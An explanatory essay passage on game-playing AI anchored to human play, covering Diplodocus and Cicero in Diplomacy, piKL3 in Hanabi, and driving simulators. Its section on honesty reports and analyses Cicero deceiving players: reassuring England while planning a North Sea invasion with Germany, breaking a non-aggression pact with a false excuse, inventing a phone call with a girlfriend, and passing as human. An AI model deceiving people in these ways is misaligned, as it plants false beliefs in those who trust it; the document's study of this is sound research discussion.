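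They agreed more about the other agents' faults. DORA attacked too many neighbors at once, and as Turkey it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. BRBot spread support orders among its neighbors, including some that would have helped a rival take BRBot's own centers. Perhaps the imitation policy it trained against responds to such offers more readily than people do.

### How human Diplodocus's own play is

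At λ = 0.0001, the penalty on Diplodocus's own orders is almost zero. An advantage in value of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of the final score, is enough to outweigh a human preference of 22,000 to 1 for the other action. At λ = 0.1, the same advantage outweighs a preference of only 1.01 to 1. After the first turn, the anchor therefore does little to Diplodocus's own choices except settle near-ties.

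Human play still affects that choice indirectly. Diplodocus considers at most 30 candidates for each player, and the network that proposes them learned partly from humanlike types. Above all, the human model predicts what the other six players will do, which can make conventional orders the best ones available. If a neighbor is likely to respond to a supporting order as people usually do, giving that order raises the agent's expected score, so an agent that maximizes only its score will give it. That may be why the experts found Diplodocus humanlike even though almost nothing penalizes it for playing differently.

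Diplodocus also breaks with custom when doing so gives it an advantage. Expert 3 noted that some of Diplodocus-Low's moves were stronger than a person's and not what one would expect from a person. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes a professional player describing a game in which Diplodocus entered an Austrian home center early on, which no-press players often take as an act of war, and finished in an extremely strong position. The player said that Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of no-press Diplomacy.

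## Cicero: planning and negotiating with people

Diplodocus plays Diplomacy without messages. In the full game, players talk privately in pairs before each set of orders, proposing joint attacks, passing on rumors and making promises they are free to break. Cicero, which Meta AI announced in November 2022, plays the full game and writes its own messages in English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain how they combined a language model with the regularized search of the earlier agents. Their training data consisted of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, about 40,000 of which included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in all.

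### One turn, from prediction to message

Cicero updates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. It first uses an imitation policy, called the anchor, to predict the probabilities of each player's orders from the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations. Cicero then collects 60 candidate actions per player, half from the anchor and half from a policy that learned by self-play and ignores messages, and keeps the 35 that the anchor rates most likely.

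The search then improves these predictions, drawing a λ for each player at random as in Diplodocus. The six possible values run from 0.001 to 0.3, higher than in Diplodocus, so the predictions stay closer to people's habits and to what they have said. Cicero runs a separate search of 256 iterations for each pair made up of itself and one other player, while the remaining five follow the self-play policy. It does this because conversations are private. If Cicero, as Italy, has told Austria about a move to Venice, a joint search over all seven players, as in Diplodocus, would let France prepare for a move it knows nothing about.

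The other players also make deals that Cicero can't see. Germany may have agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and separate predictions would too often pair support for one with a move to the other. Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gives more weight to those that the self-play policy, which predicts all seven players jointly, finds likely together. It then chooses the single action a with the highest value of

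u(a) + λ · ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u(a) is its expected score against those combinations and τ(a) is the anchor's probability. This is the usual objective for a policy that always plays a, because such a policy diverges from the anchor by −ln τ(a). An action that the anchor rates ten times less likely than another has to be worth 0.7 percentage points more of the final score.

Cicero pairs its chosen action with an action for the player it is writing to, and Bakhtin and colleagues call the pair an intent. According to the paper's supplement, Cicero considers only partner actions with at least a tenth of the probability of the partner's most likely one, both in the search's prediction and in a model of what people would discuss at that point. It then picks the one that is best for itself. Suppose both models give Austria a 60 percent chance of holding its position, 30 percent of supporting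 Cicero into Bulgaria, and 4 percent of leaving Serbia undefended. An undefended Serbia might help Cicero most, but 4 percent is below the 6 percent cutoff, so Cicero asks for the support.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes each message based on the intent, the board and the conversation. To teach it to follow intents, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the orders they were about. They trained another model to predict these orders from conversations, because the orders players actually gave would make poor labels, since people lie and change their minds. The training data left out the 5 percent of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was on the following turn. The model then labeled each message as if the conversation had ended there in agreement. On 194 messages that the researchers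 labeled by hand, it included the right orders 97 percent of the time.

Two expert players on the team rated the resulting messages in 126 situations. They judged 93 percent of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 percent of those from a model that received the board and conversation but no intent.

Several filters then check each draft. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, rejected 53 percent of the drafts in Cicero's league games. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's intended action look less likely. In a test, it caught 65 percent of the contradictions but also rejected 24 percent of the other messages. A third filter screens out messages that are honest but foolish, such as one telling England which of its centers Cicero is about to attack. Cicero writes eight drafts and estimates how each would change the recipient's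 orders. If the drafts differ enough in their effect on Cicero's expected score, it discards the worst three.

When time runs out, Cicero plays the action it most recently settled on.

### Why the anchor has to read the messages

In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, Cicero plays France, is fighting England, and has just proposed that they both stop. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85 percent confidence that the English fleet will withdraw, so it pulls back its own fleet and moves its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first. If England agrees on condition that France also abandons Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are because, according to its search, meeting the full demand would be too dangerous.

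The board is the same in all three cases, so an anchor that ignored messages would give the same prediction for each, and negotiation could not affect Cicero's plans.

Reading the messages makes a pure imitation policy easy to fool, however. In a position from the supplement, the imitation policy gives England a 94 percent chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia, which would prefer the army in Belgium, then thanks England for agreeing to send it there, though England never agreed to this. The policy now gives England an 85 percent chance of convoying the army to Belgium. People mostly send such thanks after a real agreement, and the policy has learned that the two go together without learning which causes which.

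The search corrects this as long as the bad move lowers the score enough. If the remaining 15 percent is all on Norway, the preference for Belgium counts for only half a percentage point of score at λ = 0.003, so Cicero will still go to Norway if that is better by more than half a point.

Cicero handles other players' lies in the same way. When a player promises certain orders, those orders become more likely in the anchor, and the search lowers their probability if the player would gain by doing something else. Cicero has no component that classifies incoming messages as true or false.

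### Why a language channel requires human data

Even DORA came close to an average score against people in Diplomacy without messages. A program can play this version passably without knowing human customs because orders have fixed effects. For example, a supported attack is stronger whether or not anyone understands why the player chose it.

Words have no such effects. Suppose two copies of a program have learned through self-play that "tulip" means "support me into Belgium". If both copies replaced "tulip" with any other unused word, they would win exactly as often, so the score doesn't favor the English phrase. In earlier experiments with self-play in negotiation, the agents did well at their task in a language that people couldn't interpret.

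Cicero's planner also has to stay close to human play, even though its language model already writes English. The language model learned from plans that people discuss, and it writes worse messages about other plans. Bakhtin and colleagues saw this when Cicero intended to attack the player it was writing to, because people seldom announce an attack honestly and the model had few examples. A planner that strayed far from human play would often produce such unfamiliar intents. Errors also accumulate, because the model imitates its own earlier messages, so one incoherent message makes another more likely.

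The value function does not use messages. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much compute, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on games without them, using a fixed anchor that predicts the orders of all seven players together. Human allies coordinate their moves, so this anchor captures the effects of their private talks as correlations between their orders.

### Forty games in a blitz league

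Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the game year 1908. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game.

Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, more than double the 12.4 percent average of its 82 opponents. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's, because the other six players in a game split the rest of the score. Cicero's advantage is slightly smaller when compared with the 14.3 percent an average player would score in an even game, which it exceeded by a factor of 1.8.

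According to the announcement, Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. The player scores listed in the supplement are consistent with this, placing Cicero fourth of 46. The three people above it averaged 35.1 percent over 11 games, 30.4 percent over four and 27.5 percent over two. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, Cicero came second. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

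These results show that Cicero was a strong player in that league, but not that it was better than the best people there. The leader's 9-point margin over 11 games could be luck, as could much of any margin over so few games.

Users of the website are told that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that one of the seven players in their game was a program. Bakhtin and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because they expected disclosure to spoil the measurement of its strength, since people treat programs differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. After the study ended, the team informed everyone and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

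No player wrote anything during the games to suggest they suspected Cicero was a program, though one raised the possibility in a chat afterwards. But people who aren't looking for a program may miss signs of one, especially with five minutes per turn.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero with players who knew they faced a computer. They ran 24 games with ten-minute turns. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. Players guessed throughout which opponents were programs. The F-score of their guesses, which combines the share of accusations that were right with the share of programs found, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end.

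The paper concludes that people can reliably spot Cicero once they know it may be playing. The F-score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because about two thirds of each person's opponents were programs. If the score measures detection of Cicero, a player who labeled every opponent as Cicero would have scored about 0.8.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of them, Mike Lewis, claimed that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues quote both claims and reject them based on the published game logs.

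The case that Cicero is honest rests on how it writes messages. It conditions each message on the orders it currently plans to give. Its language model learned how messages relate to orders from labels meant to reflect sincere talk, and a filter removes drafts that contradict the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this design knowing that it could reveal Cicero's plans to an enemy.

Park and colleagues describe how Cicero treated other players. In one game, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was satisfied, it told Germany they could go ahead. In another game, Cicero, playing as Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first. After its computers went down for ten minutes, Cicero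 explained its absence by telling a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero can attack a former ally even if every message it sent matched its plan at the time, because it plans only the current turn. An intent also lists orders for the next turn, but to save time these come from a model that imitates what people tend to propose, so a promise about the next turn isn't based on a plan. When that turn comes, Cicero runs a new search.

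The earlier promise still affects Cicero's choice then, because the anchor takes it as input. Suppose the anchor gives keeping the promise 100 times the probability of breaking it. At λ = 0.003, that preference is worth 1.4 percentage points of the final score, and Cicero will attack if the search estimates that attacking would gain more than that. The value function doesn't take messages as input, so the estimated gain doesn't account for the broken promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero does not model how its messages affect a relationship over the course of a game.

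Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't excuse the North Sea case, because Cicero reassured England after agreeing with Germany on the attack. That order of events rules out an innocent change of mind about whether to attack, but it doesn't establish that Cicero planned to create a false belief. If the invasion was to come on a later turn, the reassurance could have matched Cicero's orders for the current turn, and the filter tests messages only against those orders. In the league games, a separate machine also handled each conversation, so messages to one player could lag behind what Cicero had just agreed with another.

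The part of Cicero closest to deliberate manipulation is the filter that discards draft messages based on how they would affect the recipient's orders. It can drop a frank message and keep a misleading one, as long as the misleading one does not contradict the current plan.

The lie about a girlfriend has a simpler cause, which is Cicero's closeness to human behavior. Cicero learned to write from people, who do make phone calls and have girlfriends. The team had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "internet" and "timezone", to stop it from inventing a personal life, but this lie got through.

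Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, regardless of what goes on inside the system. By that definition, their examples show that Cicero deceived people. To a player who lost the North Sea, it matters little whether Cicero lied or made a statement that was honest at the time but soon stopped being true. The claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" is defensible only if intention requires already planning the betrayal when making the promise. But a handful of cases from the logs are too few to establish whether Cicero was "largely" honest, because that depends on how often it deceived people.

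Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments by training a parser to extract promised orders from messages, then comparing these with the orders players gave. The parser flagged a broken commitment in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2 percent of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. By this measure Cicero was more honest than its opponents. But it sent about twice as many messages per seat, so the number of flagged commitments per player per game was nearly the same, about 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

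About half of the betrayals the parser flagged were false positives, and it could not detect betrayals of a general alliance, the kind that Park and colleagues describe. The counts suggest that Cicero broke its word on specific orders about as often as people do, in a game where players expect broken promises.

Players, however, marked 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they correctly identified only five of the lies that people told one another. By their own annotations, they also lied to Cicero more often, in about 5 percent of their messages to it, compared with about 2 percent of their messages to other people.

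### Did Cicero win by negotiating?

In its 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, Meta said the agent negotiated so well that people often preferred it to human partners. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude instead that it wins through tactics.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people. Cicero held 59 percent of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. The number of supply centers at the end is a better comparison. Averaged over the seven countries, Cicero finished with 6.0 centers and people with 3.3. The gap was largest for Austria, at 7.9 to 1.0, and nearly zero for Italy, at 4.1 to 3.9.

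To isolate the effect of language, researchers ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Those three sent ordinary English in some games, only messages about concrete game actions in others, and random messages from old games in the rest. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, with a margin of error that includes zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers.

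That experiment shows that meaningful messages add little among copies of Cicero. They could still matter with people, who are easier to persuade. In a related test in the supplement, one altered Cicero played six opponents of a single type, over 280 games per pairing.

| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
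| Cicero without intents | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero, sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero, value function learned from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |

In the first column, more messages raise the score to 50 percent and silence cuts it to 11 percent. This doesn't prove that talk is decisive, because the imitation agents have learned that friends write to each other often, so they treat anyone who writes often as a friend. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the number of messages almost entirely determined the score and that their content hardly mattered. Removing the intents, which make messages sensible, did not lower the score.

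Against six Ciceros, cutting off communication lowered the score by 3.8 points, and replacing the value function lowered it by 6.1. Both communication and better position evaluation contribute, but position evaluation contributes more. This supports Wongkamjan and colleagues' view that tactics are important, but not the stronger idea that Cicero could do without language.

Bakhtin and colleagues measured coordination more directly in Cicero's league games with people, by counting how often one player supported another's move and the other player made it. Cicero averaged 2.6 of these per game. The orders it had planned at the start of each turn, before any conversation, would have produced 2.1, and Diplodocus-High's orders in the same positions would have produced 1.6. Conversation therefore helped Cicero coordinate with people, though the people in those games coordinated more often, 3.5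 times per game.

People were also more persuasive than Cicero. Before each negotiation, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded the orders each player planned to give. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted an order that was not in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 percent.

Cicero's design may account for part of that difference. It proposes only orders that its partner is already fairly likely to give, so it has fewer chances to change a partner's mind. The players also knew that programs were present and distrusted messages they thought came from Cicero, which partly explains the low rate. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the league, where nobody knew a program was playing.

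### Agents built on general language models

Cicero needed a language model trained on Diplomacy conversations, but general-purpose models can now play the full game without that training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that presents the game to any such model as text. Improving the description of the board step by step let a 24-billion-parameter model finish games reliably without special training. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately.

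These models lack Cicero's kind of human anchor, since they don't get their orders from an imitation policy and aren't penalized for departing from one. They write understandable English because they learned from human text, and they still do because nobody has trained them further by self-play in Diplomacy. The strength comparisons don't measure whether their orders resemble those of human players.

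DipLLM, the fine-tuned model from Xu and colleagues, retains an anchor indirectly, because its training target includes the penalty for unusual orders. But it beat Cicero in games without messages, so its wins don't measure what Cicero gains from conversation. In the main comparison, both programs also played without search to save time.

Other recent work uses Diplomacy to study the models' behavior. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) runs each of its Diplomacy set-ups once with negotiation and once without, which separates skill at the board from skill in conversation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticizes the field for concentrating on who wins, and uses a language model to label the tactics in each message to compare models with people. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive,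 a check that Cicero never ran on the messages it received.

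## Hanabi: cooperating with strangers through a human anchor

In the card game Hanabi, all players share one score, so nobody gains from misleading a partner, whereas Diplomacy players had good reason to distrust Cicero's messages. Teams of capable players still fail when they misunderstand each other. Hu and colleagues built piKL3, a Hanabi program that uses a human anchor to play well with people it has never met.

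### Hints and conventions

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s, and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. The team tries to build a stack in each color from 1 to 5, and each correctly played card scores one point, for a maximum of 25.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint identifies every card of one color or rank in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which the team can regain by discarding. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses a life, and a team that loses three lives scores zero.

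Hints are scarce, so experienced players read more into them than their literal content. Under the "good touch" convention, players only hint cards that the team will eventually play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) shows two language models failing to coordinate on this convention in a small version of the game. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to get GPT 5.2 to play a red 1, but the hint also pointed to a second yellow 1, which was useless because a yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT 5.2 treated both cards as playable and chose the older one, the yellow, with only one life available.

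Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, estimated how much people rely on such inferences. They calculated the chance that each played card would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal hints. In 425 games on the site hanab.live, people's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this predicted. The site's community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players may rely on conventions less. Part of the gap may come from a simpler habit of hinting playable cards.

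As in Diplomacy, programs trained by self-play develop their own conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) notes that policies that score well together fail with partners trained separately.

### Why a best response to imitation can fail

A common remedy is to use trial and error to train a best response to an imitation policy. This would be ideal if the imitation were perfect.

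But the imitation policy is a poor substitute for a good player. Jacob and colleagues trained one on about 236,000 games from the site Board Game Arena, in which people averaged 15.88 points. When the policy chose moves at random according to their probabilities, it averaged only 8.81 with a copy of itself, since a few unlikely blunders can lose the team all its points. Always playing the most probable move raised the average to 19.72. That is above the human average, but two copies of one policy share conventions that strangers online may not. A program trained with this partner still gets little practice with strong players.

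Training can also exploit the imitation policy's quirks. If people almost never give a certain hint in some situation, the imitation policy has little data on how to respond and might happen to play its newest card. The best response can then learn to give that hint whenever it wants the newest card played, which scores points in training but confuses a human partner.

Hu and colleagues' best-response policy averaged 23.19 points when paired with their imitation policy, which scored 19.72 when paired with itself. They suspect that the best response overfit to the imitation policy, because the score is so high for such a weak partner. But a better player would raise the team's score even without overfitting, so the score alone isn't proof.

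### Searching without seeing your own cards

A Hanabi search has to estimate the player's hand before choosing a move. Jacob and colleagues trained a second network to propose likely hands from the history of the game. For each legal move, the search samples hands from this network, makes the move, and plays out the rest of the game using the imitation policy for both players. The average final score is the move's value in the usual formula. Because these values are in points, λ has to be much larger than in Diplomacy.

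The table shows how well one searching player predicted human moves, and what two searching players scored together.

| λ | Human moves matched | Score, moves drawn at random | Score, top move only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| 10 | about as many as imitation | 15.23 | 21.98 |
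| Imitation, no search | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |

At λ = 10, search predicts people's moves as well as imitation does and scores much higher. With random draws, its score comes close to the human average of 15.88.

Removing the penalty lowers the score by more than 3 points compared with λ = 0.5 when both players choose their top move. Each player's search assumes that the other follows the imitation policy, which is badly wrong unless the penalty keeps it nearly true. The network that predicts hands also becomes less reliable in unfamiliar games. Search without a penalty scored 23.49 when only one player searched and calculated the possible hands exactly. The penalty therefore seems to help mainly by keeping the search's approximations accurate.

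### The three steps of piKL3

piKL3 first uses this search to build a better model of human players. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 games in which each player drew a λ from a distribution centered on 1, 2, 5 or 10, much as Diplodocus draws a λ for each player in Diplomacy. They trained a new network to imitate these games, with the center of the distribution as an input, so that one network could represent partners of different skill. Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

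The procedure can repeat, with the new network replacing the imitation policy in the simulated games. The anchor remains the original imitation policy throughout, as in Diplodocus's training. In Hanabi, one round was enough. Playing with a copy of itself, the new model scored 21.81 at λ = 10, 22.06 at λ = 5 and 22.66 at λ = 1.

The scores across the range differ by less than a point, and even the lowest is well above the average human score. The model therefore probably represents various competent partners better than beginners, although Hu and colleagues describe the range as running from average to exceptional players.

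In the second step, Hu and colleagues train a partner for this model, which draws a new λ setting for each game. They use Q-learning, which estimates the points a player can still expect after taking an action a, given everything the player has seen so far, h. The modified update is

Q(h, a) ← r + γ · Q(h′, a\*),

where a\* is the action a′ that maximizes Q(h′, a′) + λ · ln τ(a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, h′ is the history at the next step, and τ is the original imitation policy. Ordinary Q-learning picks the a\* with the highest Q. The added term favors actions that people are likely to take, but it affects only the choice of a\*, so Q still measures game points, with no bonus for human likeness.

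λ is only 0.1 in this step. If people are 500 times more likely to give an ordinary hint than a strange one, the strange hint has to be worth 0.62 more points for the program to choose it. An ordinary best response would choose it for any advantage at all. The trained partner scored between 22.99 and 23.34 with the human model at the settings above, better than the model did with itself.

The third step is to search during play. People sometimes create situations that never came up in training, where the trained network may choose a terrible move. Simulating the rest of the game usually reveals such a mistake. The search uses the trained partner as its anchor, with λ = 2, and assumes the human follows a version of the human model that doesn't require the person's level as input. An advantage of a quarter of a point multiplies a move's odds by only 1.13, but if a move would lose the last life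 and 16 points with it, the odds shift by a factor of about 3,000 toward the safe alternative.

λ therefore does a different job in each step, as the last column of this table illustrates.

| Step | Anchor | λ | Extra points needed to offset a 10-to-1 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling people | Imitation policy | About 1 to 10 | 2.3 to 23 |
| Training a partner | Imitation policy | 0.1 | 0.23 |
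| Search during play | Trained partner | 2 | 4.6 |

### Games with strangers

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through game forums, social media and advertisements. Each tester was to play one game with piKL3, one with the ordinary best response and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, the players were anonymous and could not chat, and both programs paused before moving so that they would be harder to tell from a human.

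| Testers, by self-reported level | With a human expert | With the best response to imitation | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts when playing with a varied group of strangers. Its lead of 2.6 points is about 1.4 standard errors if the two averages are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. Comparing the results tester by tester might give a firmer answer, but would require the individual scores.

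Human experts did very well with other experts, who probably knew the same conventions, but badly with beginners. The 42 testers who were not experts averaged 11.7 points when paired with a human expert and about 16.5 when paired with either program. The programs had learned from the mixed population of players on Board Game Arena, whereas many experts play elsewhere.

The experiment found no significant difference between piKL3 and the ordinary best response. piKL3 scored lower with beginners and intermediate players, and its small overall lead came from the experts and the two newcomers.

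### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues then tested whether piKL3's advantage would hold with strong players. Experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games. They knew which program they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point.

Teams averaged 22.23 points and had perfect scores in 31.9 percent of their 113 games with piKL3, compared with 21.21 points and 22.5 percent in 111 games with the best response. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the difference in average score and 0.058 for the difference in perfect games, and call both results suggestive.

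That is somewhat generous. The p-values match one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12. The experts also played repeatedly, so the games are not fully independent. Because they had time to learn each program's habits, this is a weaker test of cooperation with strangers.

There were too few games to test the three steps separately. If piKL3 really is better, its advantage could come from the stronger human model, the preference for human actions in training, or the extra search during play.

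### Partners trained without human data

A program may not need human games to cooperate with people. Off-belief learning starts with a policy that interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys little beyond its literal meaning. The next level interprets actions as choices made by the first-level policy, and so on. Hints carry more meaning at each level, but that meaning comes from reasoning about why a partner would give the hint, which people can also do.

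Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared this method with several that use human data. They tested the methods with AI "human proxies" rather than people. To build the proxies, they trained a policy to imitate play in 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved it by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Most of the competing methods could use only a public set of 1,858 games.

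| Method | Human games available | Score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Best response to imitation | Small set | 19.41 |
| Self-play anchored to imitation | Small set | 12.76 |
| Imitation | Small set | 2.12 |
| Best response to imitation | Full set | 22.59 |
| Human proxies | Full set | 22.76 |

When little human data was available, the method that used none did best. With the full dataset, the ranking changed and the anchored method improved by 10 points, since the proxies came from anchored self-play. But the methods that used the full dataset also had an unusual advantage, because their test partners had learned from the same games. The plain best response's high score therefore doesn't show that it avoids exploiting quirks, because the proxies may share them.

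The ranking also depends on whom the test partner imitates. According to Hu and colleagues, methods without human data, including off-belief learning, score around 16 points with an imitation policy similar to theirs. Players on hanab.live follow a published set of conventions, which may make policies that imitate them more predictable partners.

In a separate experiment on the anchor's effect, Dizdarević and colleagues trained copies of one imitation policy by self-play with different penalties, where λ is the penalty's share of the training objective. Without a penalty, the policy's rate of matching human moves fell from 67 to 33 percent. It became stronger with its own copies but worked badly with the original imitation policy, much like the Diplomacy agents that started from human play and then drifted. At λ = 0.13, it matched 61 percent of human moves and scored 23.42 in self-play, the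 highest of any setting. At λ = 0.7, it matched 67 percent but lost all its points in 113 of 5,000 games.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) warns that researchers rarely check whether rankings based on artificial partners hold with people. But some evidence from real players suggests that a program can communicate well without imitating them. Fukushima and colleagues analyzed 2,040 earlier games between people and three hand-written programs. People's plays failed 34.4 percent of the time with a program that just gave informative hints, but only 14.4 percent of the time with one of the two programs that chose hints according to the action they were meant to prompt. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the advantage of the intent-based programs also appeared within individual participants' games.

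In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that human data helped an agent coordinate with people in a different task. They studied 3,456 simulated encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle, each trying to cross first without a collision. From these they derived principles such as making one's intentions clear early and yielding when the other side has the advantage. An agent trained to follow the principles earned nearly four times the total score of a baseline strategy, and 43 percent more than pairs of people. Its training included no penalty for departing from an imitation policy, so the result supports using human data more than it supports anchoring.

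## Whether closeness to human moves limits playing strength

Agents designed to stay close to human play have finished near the top of Diplomacy tournaments, while plain imitation policies in chess and Go play worse than the people they copy. The table compares the systems that add search, engine scores or self-play to a human model. Changes in prediction accuracy are in percentage points, relative to the imitation policy alone.

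| System | Source of the values | What sets the closeness | Change in human prediction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search with Maia 1900 (chess) | Human games | c = 2, 50 simulations | Up 1.1 points | Wins 88% against the bare network |
| Tree search (Go) | Human games | c = 2, 50 simulations | Up 0.7 points | Wins 88% against the bare network |
| Allie, adaptive search | Human games | c, scaled to the length of the search | Up 0.2 points | Up 392 rating points against 2500-rated players |
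| KataGo with its human network | Self-play | The user's settings | Not reported | Developers' guess: possibly mildly superhuman |
| Matilda | Stockfish | Learned from human games | Up 7.3 points above 3000 | Not tested |
| piKL-Hedge | Human games | λ = 0.1 | About the same | 21% against six imitation policies (14% is even) |
| piKL-Hedge | Human games | λ = 0.001 | Below imitation, above search without a penalty | 53% in the same test |
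| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | λ = 0.0001 in play | Not reported for its own orders | 27% against people |
| Cicero | Self-play with a human anchor | λ = 0.003 in play | Not reported | 26% against people |
| Hanabi search | Games simulated with the imitation policy | λ = 2 | Down 1.2 points | From 19.7 to 22.9 points with a copy of itself |

The opponents and scoring differ too much to rank the systems by the last column. But in chess, Go and Hanabi, and for piKL-Hedge at λ = 0.1, a moderate setting made the program clearly stronger and changed its accuracy at predicting human moves by little more than a percentage point.

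### λ as a control on strength

These results support using λ, or the exploration constant in tree search, to adjust playing strength. A designer can start from an imitation policy and lower the penalty until the program is strong enough. The first gains in strength come with little or no loss of similarity to human moves.

The first gains in strength require only a small departure from human play. When λ is large compared with the differences in value between moves, the regularized policy gains about V/λ in expected value and diverges from the anchor by about V/(2λ²) nats, where V is the variance of the moves' values under the human probabilities. Halving λ therefore doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. In the earlier position with three moves, V is 0.0021, so at λ = 1 the gain is about 0.002 and the divergence is about 0.001 nats.

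Jacob and colleagues point out that an older program, DeepMind's AlphaStar, reached expert human level in the video game StarCraft II after self-play training that penalized departures from an imitation policy. Its designers added the penalty to help exploration and keep its strategies varied, not to make it play like a person.

A designer can easily set the penalty too high. In a mixed pool of Diplomacy agents, piKL-Hedge at λ = 0.1 scored less than half as much as the same search without a penalty. No one has shown that a designer can choose λ in advance to get an opponent of a given strength. Allie comes closest, but its level depends mainly on the rating it receives as input, and search makes up the shortfall against strong players.

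Similar results have appeared in driving simulators. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars by self-play, rewarding them only for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road. Adding a KL penalty toward an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions from 2.1 to 0.7 percent of test scenarios and raised a realism score from 0.680 to 0.725. However, the cars left the road more often (1.4 percent against 0.6), and the share that arrived safely stayed at about 97 percent. The policies drove much better than the imitation policies used as their anchors. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving was more realistic, at 0.755, but had at-fault collisions in 1.6 percent of scenarios. The other vehicles in these tests replayed recorded trips and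 could not react, so this was not a test with human drivers. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) and *SPACeR* (2025) had already used KL penalties in driving, the latter with a reference model trained on about 500,000 recorded scenarios. In simulated racing, *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) reports policies that beat a professional's lap times and finds that adding an imitation loss makes the driving more humanlike.

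### How small departures add up over a game

There is a less reassuring way to read the same results. If a program can gain so much strength while its moves still look human, then the likeness of individual moves may put no useful ceiling on what it achieves. The mathematics of KL divergence supports this. (The figures in this part are the author's own arithmetic, not published results.)

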